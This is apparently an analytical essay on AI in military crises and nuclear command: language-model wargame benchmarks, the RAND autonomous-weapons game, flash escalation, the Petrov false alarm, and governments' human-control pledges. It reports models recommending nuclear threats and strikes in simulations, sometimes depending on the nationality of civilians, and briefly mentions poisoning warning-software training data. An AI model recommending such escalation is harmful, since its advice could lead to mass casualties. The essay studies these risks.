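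The largest of the newer studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses single questions instead of games. The study comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. It has 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

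When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, its answers all agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the answers for China that the researchers read closely mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike had less effect, at most 8 percentage points for any model.

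In a more informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked newer models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own side's civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the other side's civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. This is one writer's experiment with one dilemma, but it suggests that an army cannot assume that a newer model, or even a closely related one, will behave like the one it tested.

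### Why a good average can hide a nuclear attack

A low average escalation score can hide severe violence. In Rivera's figures for the peaceful scenario, Llama 2 Chat averaged only 4.4 to GPT-4's 9.8, but it carried out about six violent actions per game and four nuclear attacks across ten games. GPT-4 committed no violence in its ten games. It scored higher mainly because it took about three times as many actions, and its many small provocations added up to more points than Llama's fewer but more severe actions.

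Percentages can mislead in a similar way. In the same scenario, only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear attacks, but the eight countries together took about 570 actions per two-week simulation, so each simulation had an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks.

The number of decisions also explains part of the gap between Jensen's results and Payne's. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 32 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The remaining gap to Payne's 95% presumably comes from the scenarios, the rules and the players' reactions to each other.

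Agreement with experts should be interpreted with the same caution. Lamparth's count of matching actions gives an order to fire at Chinese vessels the same weight as an order to gather intelligence. So a model could match the human teams on 20 of the 21 actions, or 95%, and differ only on the one that starts a war. A model can also be both unusually restrained and unusually dangerous. In Jensen's test, Gemini chose "no escalation" more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but also chose nuclear use most often.

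### From a game to a war

A model's behaviour in a wargame should be compared with that of people in the same game, who also escalate. Payne compares the models' behaviour with the real world, where no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders are afraid of nuclear war and players in a game don't face its consequences. Of Lamparth's human teams that made de-escalatory choices in the first move, 65% made aggressive ones in the second. The figure was 73% for GPT-4, which is within the margin of error, and 86% for GPT-4o. Human players also escalated in a RAND wargame described in the next section.

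Games tend to encourage action, and Payne's rules directly rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, with some limits on strategic nuclear threats, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had reason to learn that restraint loses. In a real crisis, a state that declines to match a provocation may lose nothing, and its opponent may want a way out too. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that each model played both roles and kept its own style in each. That is a good answer to the complaint about roles, but it does not address the scoring, which was the same for every model.

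Training data may also push the models towards escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in private. A model trained on public texts therefore learns the threats without the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts. League and Dawson's early games count somewhat against it, since their players had presumably learned from much the same books and still found peaceful ways out.

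Panda and Reddie mainly object that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between models can teach us only about models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how a crisis between human leaders would go. It matters less if the worry is that leaders will take advice from models, because then we need to know how the models tend to behave.

There is no evidence that any state lets a language model make such decisions. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), although he added that models already advise human strategists. Most nuclear-armed states have pledged to keep people in control, and Scale AI says in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) that it does not think AI should make nuclear decisions. The more likely danger is that somebody accepts a model's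 bad recommendation. The games between models do not measure this risk, because they had no human player who could reject a model's choice.

Inconsistent advice also creates a problem for accountability. An officer who already favours a nuclear threat can ask a model the same question until it recommends one, then report that the system supported the plan. Judging by Jensen's figures, this would often work. The officer's superiors could discover it only if the system kept every question and answer, including those the officer discarded.

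Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames involving language models should not inform plans or policy without a safety case, meaning a documented, auditable argument that the system is safe for that use. Matlin would still use such games as stress tests, to expose failures in models that might influence decisions. This seems the right way to read the results so far, because even a badly designed game can show that a model is capable of launching nuclear weapons, but a model that doesn't launch them in one game might still do so under a different deadline. Matlin also warns that the model acting as umpire can cause escalation. In Rivera's game, for example, a hostile summary of the day's events could have provoked the next day's attacks.

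### A fair comparison with people

A fair comparison would give people and models the same briefing, objectives, options and scoring. It would also let both write their own moves, because fixed options distort the answers. When Jensen's team added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers, often to combine two of the listed options or attach conditions to one. The human players would need to resemble the people who would make the decision. Lamparth's experts leaned towards an American point of view, so their choices are a poor standard for a model that advises Pakistan or China.

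Comparing the consistency of models and people would also require people to answer the same questions more than once. Models gave five identical answers to only 43% of the escalation questions, but that figure is hard to interpret because nobody has asked a group of generals the same questions five times, a month apart. Experts disagree with each other and might also change their own answers.

Since armies mainly want models as advisers, the most useful experiment would compare expert teams that can consult a model with similar teams that can't. All teams would receive the same statement of the president's intent, and judges who didn't know which teams had used the model would decide whether each plan respected it. If the teams with a model escalated more, or departed from the president's intent more often, the model would be causing deviations even though a person had made every decision.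 If they did better, the result would support the view that AI can correct human mistakes. Some games should have tight deadlines, since time pressure may change both the advice and how carefully people check it.

Rare choices are the hardest to compare. If none of 48 teams launches a nuclear attack, the true rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 games without a single attack. A model can play 300 games quickly and cheaply, but doing the same with teams the size of Lamparth's would take more than 1,300 experts, far more than any study has used. Researchers may therefore know how often a model recommends a catastrophic action without knowing how often experts would. A government that wanted to use the model would then have to set an acceptable rate itself and explain it to voters.

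## Automatic responses in a crisis between states

An officer can reject a language model's advice, but a weapon on an automatic setting may fire before anyone knows why. In a crisis, two rival states may keep many such weapons close together. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, used a wargame with human players to explore what could happen. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act because the consequences would be too severe.

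### The RAND wargame

The game was set in a future where China was the strongest power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would cause escalation that was just as fast.

According to a 2020 summary by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, the two sides used their machines differently. On the US and Japanese side, people made most of the decisions and most of the forces at risk were uncrewed. China left many decisions to AI, including a central decision-support system called Laoshi, but it had modernised more slowly and more of its ships and submarines had crews.

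China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, which did little harm because the carrier was not very modern. US and Japanese ships then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The ships' missile defences were set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

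Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies judged this unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack that damaged the allied fleets and caused more casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

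Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring, but she said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation.

The moves the Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes only partly support that conclusion. People on the allied side chose to sink the submarine, which turned a contest between machines into a war with casualties. The earlier trouble came from a blockade that the Americans could not interpret and from attacks that seemed low-stakes because nobody died, and neither problem depends much on speed.

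RAND judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, and most likely when those roles are reversed. The allies had the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting while China chose when to escalate.

The researchers called their work exploratory and asked for more games. Other players might have ignored the cargo ship or never tried the blockade, so one game cannot show how likely such a war is. It can still reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked.

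### Less time to decide

Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, explains in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state facing weapons able to act at machine speed will fear a sudden, crippling attack. If it waits, it may have to fight back with whatever survives, so it has a reason to strike first even if it would prefer peace. Its opponent can work this out, and then has a reason to strike even earlier.

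Once fighting starts, it may move too fast for leaders to exchange messages and look for a way out. Armed forces try to act faster than the enemy can decide, which worked well against Iraq and Serbia. Laird argues that this is dangerous against a nuclear-armed state, because an enemy who cannot keep up may also be unable to negotiate an end to the fighting, and may use nuclear weapons for fear of losing.

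The pressure for speed is also self-reinforcing. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events happen faster than humans can react, as in cyber warfare. But he added that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the United States to reconsider.

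Automation can also give leaders more time. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation could make military communications harder to disrupt. A government that expects to be able to give orders after an attack has less reason to rush, so automating its communications network may calm a crisis that automated weapons would make worse.

### Missed signals and unordered shots

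Governments in a crisis often signal restraint by doing less, such as flying fewer patrols or pulling a ship back. Laird fears that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity would treat this as an opening and attack harder. They might also misclassify a show of resolve as preparations to attack.

People misread signals too. In the RAND game, China's AI chose to blockade one port with one ship, and the move baffled the American players. It could have been a mild warning, a test or a mistake, and the Chinese players might not have been able to explain it even if the Americans had asked.

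A shot that nobody ordered may be the hardest action for another state to interpret. In March 2022 India accidentally launched an unarmed cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India took two days to publicly acknowledge the accident. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three air force officers. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and only one missile had crossed the border. During a standoff, with Pakistani weapons set to return fire, an explanation two days later would have come far too late.

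An opponent can also misread the purpose of a deliberate attack. Laird imagines NATO attacking air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad with drone swarms to help drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic states. Moscow could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces, which rely on some of the same networks.

### Flash escalation

Altmann and Sauer also worry about two automated forces reacting to each other. They describe opposing swarms so close together that the software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, by evading or firing before they are destroyed. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a malfunction or a sudden turn could set off the first shot.

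Strategists compare automatic military responses with programs that set prices or trade shares. In 2011 an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers' algorithms kept reacting to each other's prices. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential role in a sudden collapse of American share prices. Strategists call the military equivalent a "flash war", a term also used in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that if several states have policies of automatic retaliation, a false alarm could become a full-scale war before people intervene.

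Automatic responses can escalate a crisis even when every program works as intended. Suppose two armies, hoping to discourage further attacks, program their weapons to answer any attack with 25% more firepower than they received. If each reply takes two seconds, one stray shot will lead within a minute to a reply about 800 times as large. If a person took ten minutes to approve each reply, the same 30 replies would take five hours, and somebody would probably stop the exchange.

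Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, halted the 2010 crash. Exchanges can impose such rules on every trader, and they later cancelled many of the trades. Altmann and Sauer stress that no authority can impose such rules on rival states, and that nobody can undo a missile strike.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in one respect, because a trade takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and armies run out of ammunition. Runaway exchanges are therefore most plausible between forces already close together, or in cyber and electronic warfare, where the Sasakawa Peace Foundation thinks defenders must let machines react. It sees less risk in defences that only shoot down incoming missiles. It also expects the most common systems on future battlefields to be slower ones, such as loitering munitions, which leave time for a person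 to decide. Altmann and Sauer accept that the feedback requires automated weapons on both sides.

A state can also build a circuit breaker into its own weapons without a treaty. For example, it could limit how many shots a ship can fire automatically before an officer has to approve more. This would break the chain of automatic responses even if only one side did it. The limit would be risky against a large missile attack, because an enemy who knew the limit could fire one more missile than it allowed the ship to counter. It therefore suits weapons that attack other forces better than it suits missile defences.

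### Hostilities that nobody authorised

In the United States, only Congress can declare war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. These rules presuppose a decision to start fighting. If an automated patrol boat fires on a rival's ship and the rival fires back, hostilities may have begun without a decision by the president or Congress.

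Democracies already let soldiers fire in self-defence without a vote. A captain who switches a ship's defences to automatic is using that authority in advance. It covers shooting down an incoming missile, but not attacking a patrol that has already turned away. Legislators cannot review such shots beforehand, but they can ask which units may use automatic settings, how close to a rival's forces, and who has to give permission, so that they know whom to question after a clash.

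A legislature may also find that its powers don't cover a fight between machines. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that US operations over Libya, which included drone strikes, did not count as "hostilities" under the 1973 law, partly because American forces faced so little danger. A future president could make the same argument about uncrewed ships. Altmann and Sauer add that uncrewed weapons reduce the political risk of using force, especially in democracies, because they keep soldiers out of danger. In the RAND game, the allies had lost several machines before they sank the submarine. If a parliament doesn't debate a conflict until after the first deaths, it will find the conflict much harder to oppose.

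If a weapon fires without orders, leaders have to disown the shot or defend it. If they disown it, they admit that their weapons are out of control, which their own voters may see as weakness. They may also have to withdraw every weapon that runs the same software, in the middle of a crisis. If they defend the shot, they avoid that embarrassment but adopt as policy an act nobody chose. The rival state will respond to it as policy, and legislators may have to vote on a war whose aims the government invented after the shot.

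Leaders who cannot prove that the shot was an accident have more reason to defend it, since an excuse that sounds false may be worse than none. The Indian case suggests that a government can disown a shot if it admits the mistake fairly soon and punishes someone for it. This is harder to do when software is at fault, because there may be no officer to dismiss.

### The case for putting machines in front

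Machines can also make a crisis safer. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US surveillance aircraft near the Strait of Hormuz. Donald Trump approved strikes in reply but called them off, saying they might kill 150 people, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If the aircraft had carried a crew, he would have been under much more pressure to retaliate. An uncrewed ship could also wait for a person's decision after being hit, because it has no sailors to protect.

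But the same fact makes machines more tempting targets. An Iranian commander said that his forces could have shot down a crewed American aircraft flying nearby, with 35 people aboard, but chose not to. If losing a crewed aircraft carried a 20% risk of war and losing a drone only 4%, a rival who shot down six drones instead of one crewed aircraft would raise the total risk slightly, to about 22%. The real figures are unknown, but uncrewed aircraft make crises safer only if rivals do not shoot at them much more often than at crewed ones.

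Automatic retaliation could also make a threat more believable, because an attacker could not expect a machine set to fire back to hesitate as a frightened president might. In the RAND game, players changed their systems' level of autonomy to show resolve, as the allies did during the exercise near the Senkakus. China held back on that occasion, though nobody can tell whether the autonomy setting was the reason.

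Relying on this effect has two problems. First, a rival cannot see whether a weapon is set to fire automatically. Altmann and Sauer note that remotely controlled and autonomous weapons may look identical, and that the difference may be little more than a box ticked on a screen. A government can announce that its weapons are on automatic, but the rival may think it is bluffing. Second, deterrence depends on promising the rival that it will be safe if it holds back. If a machine sometimes fires on ships that have done nothing, that promise is broken and the rival has less reason for restraint.

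RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because an attacker knows that killing soldiers will probably provoke a response, while destroying a robot is less likely to. But RAND found that allies might not see replacing crewed forces with machines as a weaker commitment to defend them.

### Agreements on incidents

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modelled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. Ships had to keep clear of the other navy's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby and stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit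 the number of ships, so neither side needed to inspect the other's fleet.

Some of this would transfer well to machines. Two navies could agree on a minimum distance between uncrewed boats and crewed ships, and on a radio or light signal that makes an approaching boat turn away. Software would follow such rules more consistently than captains, some of whom enjoyed taking risks. But a captain could recognise a dangerous situation that the rules did not cover, and software might not. The annual meetings would also have to change. An admiral could reprimand a reckless captain, but would have to ask the manufacturer to correct software that behaved dangerously, and the other navy could not easily check that the manufacturer had done so.

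Thomas Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, drew up options for uncrewed forces, ranging from a statement of new norms that the United States could draft alone to extensive negotiations with China (Breaking Defense, 2024). He and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution built a tabletop game to test them. In the game, set six years in the future, a US carrier group supports the Philippines in the South China Sea, and the United States and China have both sent large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft.

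Governments would also need evidence after an incident. Altmann and Sauer suggest "glass boxes" for a treaty requiring human control of weapons. These secure recorders would keep all the sensor and control data passing between a weapon and its operators. A state suspected of violating the treaty would hand the encrypted records to an international organisation. The records could also help a government show that nobody had ordered a shot. But a rival might suspect forgery, and would have to trust whoever read the records.

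Altmann and Sauer also considered an agreement to keep rival swarms apart or to forbid autonomous attacks on targets such as nuclear weapons. They thought states were unlikely to accept one because it would take away too much military capability. An incidents agreement has a better chance because it requires much less. It would mainly help in peacetime and early in a crisis, since navies already at war will not keep their distance from each other.

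### The US-China channel

In September 2026 the United States proposed a system for notifying China of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Both governments announced an agreement within days. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses the Trump administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence". Both governments promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

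The channel was still in development on 11 November, when the US Treasury published remarks by its secretary, Scott Bessent. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how the two governments would handle alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, as of 17 November, it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

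It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent spoke of incidents involving each country's models, which suggests he meant cases like an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. A drone that fires on a foreign ship may run a small program that neither government would call a model. Managing a naval clash would also require officers who can reach the ships involved, but the most prominent American official in the talks is the Treasury secretary.

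Even a channel that covered weapons would work only if somebody answered. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The caller would also need something useful to say. A duty officer in Washington might learn of an unordered shot from Beijing's complaint. Chinese commanders would then be deciding how to respond while the officer found out whether a person had approved the shot. Even if that took an hour, the officer could say at once that the shot was under investigation and that nearby American weapons were no longer on automatic. The second assurance would require somebody with the authority to take those weapons off automatic before the investigation finished.

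## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

A false alarm from a nuclear warning system could persuade frightened people to start a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet officer received such an alarm and did not believe it. Unlike a missile defence, which can start a war by itself if it fires by mistake, a warning system fires no weapons, but the war that people start in response to a false alarm could be much worse.

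### The alarm of 26 September 1983

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, monitoring Oko, a new network of satellites meant to detect American missile launches. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Just after midnight, as Scharre recounts in *Army of None*, Oko reported a launch, then four more. Sirens went off, and the system gave its warning the highest confidence level.

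Petrov's job was to report a launch to his superiors. He hesitated because he expected a real surprise attack to be large enough to destroy the Soviet missiles on the ground, and five missiles could not do that. He also worried that such a new system might have a bug. He called the operators of the ground-based radars, who had seen nothing. Petrov still thought the odds of a real attack were 50/50, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right, and the satellites' false alarm had been triggered by sunlight reflecting off cloud tops.

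In this case the human departed from the machine, and his judgment served his leaders' intent better than the machine's alarm did, because they wanted to know about missiles and the machine had detected sunlight. The army later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log, and the public did not hear about the alarm until the 1990s.

Scharre may give Petrov too much credit when he writes that a human "in the loop" saved humanity from potential Armageddon. Petrov had no power to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, military commanders and political leaders would still have had to believe him and order a response, and nobody knows what they would have done. Any of them could have asked about the radars, but they would have had less time than Petrov did, and their own specialist would have told them the attack was real.

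### What one success proves

An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm every two years on average, and the chance of a real attack is 1% a year. Over a century, the system would raise about 50 false alarms and one true one. That officer would be right 98% of the time but would dismiss the warning of the real attack.

People have also wrongly dismissed accurate warnings. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took the call was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, the lieutenant used his knowledge of the wider situation to discount what a machine had detected.

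The other well-known nuclear false alarms also ended well. In 1979 a training program made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty chip had a similar effect. Both times, officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Although these cases show that people can catch false alarms, we cannot tell from them how often people would dismiss a real attack, because no nuclear-armed state has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

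Petrov's reasons are better evidence of good judgment than his success. The radars gave him evidence independent of the satellites, although the lack of radar detections meant little in the first few minutes, before any missiles could have risen above the horizon. His belief about how the United States would attack came from knowledge of strategy that was not built into Oko. Engineers could write both checks into software, and a modern language model would probably classify a five-missile attack as implausible. But an enemy who learned that the software treated small attacks as false alarms could begin with a small one, aimed at the leaders in Moscow.

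### Perimeter

Soviet engineers were then finishing Perimeter, better known as the "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if the country's leaders had been killed. It entered service in 1985. After the Cold War, Soviet officers who had worked on it described how it operated. In a crisis, the high command would switch it on, and sensors would look for the light, shock waves and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the sensors detected explosions and the links to the high command had been lost, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could fire special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

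*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the dead hand as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but if the officers' accounts are right, the system automated almost everything except the last step, which was left to a crew. Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and rejected it. It is less clear how much choice the crew would have had. They would have been sealed in a bunker, unable to call anyone and with little evidence beyond the system's own readings, and their orders may have told them to launch. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders cannot tell whether it still needs a crew.

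Perimeter could also have made a false alarm less dangerous. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning was true and he was killed. But Perimeter also created a new risk that the system would misclassify an accident at a Soviet nuclear site during a communications failure as an American attack.

### An error at the first step

A government can leave the launch order to a person and still automate the warning and advice that lead up to it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes nuclear command, control and communications as a set of connected systems for monitoring threats, planning, making decisions, managing forces and carrying out orders. AI could help with any of these. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies useful roles for AI in planning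 and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and suggests that it could also strengthen human oversight. Better software might have recognised the sunlight that caused Oko's false alarm.

It is dangerous for the person who must act on a warning to see only the software's conclusion, without the evidence behind it. Petrov could check the satellite warning against the radars because the two systems were separate. The United States likewise looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. Suppose satellites and radars each raise one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, the two will overlap only about once in 26,000 years. But if one program interprets the data from both, and a fault makes it report missiles in both once every 20 years, the president would receive a false alarm that often, apparently confirmed by both sensors.

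To catch this error, the president would need evidence that the program had not processed, and time to examine it. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less if a submarine launches it from nearby. Once officers have detected the attack, assessed it and set up a call, the president may have under ten minutes to decide. Faster software could leave more of that time for thought, but RSIS warns that it could instead reduce the time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that operators under pressure may be prone to automation bias.

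Testing can only partly remove such faults. No nuclear missile attack has ever occurred, so engineers must train and test the software largely on simulations. An enemy might also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats, and the owner might not find out until a crisis.

Advice can mislead a leader even if the warning is accurate. If software drafts a list of responses and omits the option to wait, a president may choose carefully from a list in which every option is too violent. The simulated crises described earlier suggest that a language model's recommendations could also depend on small details of the question.

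### What governments have promised

All five states that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons, as have India and Pakistan. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists no such pledge from Israel or North Korea.

| Date | Who | Commitment | Legal force |
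|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National policy |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint policy statement |
| October 2022 | United States | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | National policy |
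| November 2024 | United States, China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions | Statute declaring policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications | Not binding |
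| February 2026 | India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Policy statement |
| May 2026 | United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | National policy |

Russia told the 2026 NPT review conference that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. China said in a 2025 white paper that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. None of these commitments is a treaty, so a government could drop its policy without breaking international law. The American statute is harder to drop, because only Congress can repeal it, but it states a policy and would be difficult to enforce in court.

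The pledges differ most importantly in whether they cover the evidence for a decision or only the decision itself. The White House account of the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Both governments could keep that promise while letting software produce every warning and recommendation. The statement by the United States, Britain and France goes further, because "informing" a decision includes warning and advice. The US statute mentions only the execution of the president's decisions.

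The 2022 American policy required a person to take part in "all actions critical to" informing the president. The policy of May 2026 sounds firmer because it applies "in all cases", but it omits "all actions critical to", so one officer reading out the software's conclusion might satisfy it.

### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly's resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader than most of the national pledges. It demands human control of the whole command system, including any AI in it. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other states how they carry out those policies.

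The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

Britain, France and the United States appeared to vote against their own policy by opposing the resolution. According to RSIS, they explained that the text ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command systems, and China gave a similar reason for abstaining. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. The American, British and French objection suggests that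 these governments want to remain free to use AI in warning and planning, which a promise covering only the launch decision would allow.

States without nuclear weapons have kept pressing the nuclear-armed states, with little result so far. The 2026 NPT review conference did not address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December 2026, the 75 members of a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine had boycotted the meeting, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

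### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. Neither government has published a text of the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how it will work.

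AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first wording would bar the United States and China from using drones that choose their own targets, such as those in Ukraine. The second might allow them, since one drone strike is hardly a major action.

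He did not mention nuclear weapons, but either version of the understanding would cover a nuclear launch, which is a major military action. However, it would require only that a human be "involved", which is weaker than the "human control" that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024. An officer who presses a button whenever a computer recommends a launch would count as involved. Because the understanding has no text, the 2024 statement remains the clearer commitment, though it is unclear how firmly the Trump administration considers itself bound by it.

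### Why a pledge is hard to check

A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is harder to verify than a limit on missiles, which inspectors can count. To check the pledge, inspectors would have to examine the command system, which every nuclear power keeps secret because an enemy who understood it could try to disable it. Even if a state allowed this, its engineers could replace the software after the inspectors left.

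The inspectors would also need an agreed definition of human control. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds no shared understanding of terms such as "human control" and "human in the loop". Russia has objected to using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it. An inspector who found two officers with keys could confirm that people took part in a launch, but not whether those officers would ever refuse or whether the warning that reached them had come from a faulty program.

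### Why states might keep it anyway

Leaders have selfish reasons to keep the launch decision. A machine that launched by mistake could cause the destruction of its own country, and dictators in particular are reluctant to give anyone else, human or machine, the power to start a war. Most large nuclear powers would also gain very little from handing over the decision, because they have submarines that can retaliate after an attack. A state that secretly broke a pledge to keep the decision in human hands would therefore endanger itself and gain little over its rival. By contrast, a state that secretly exceeds a limit on missiles by a hundred may gain a real advantage.

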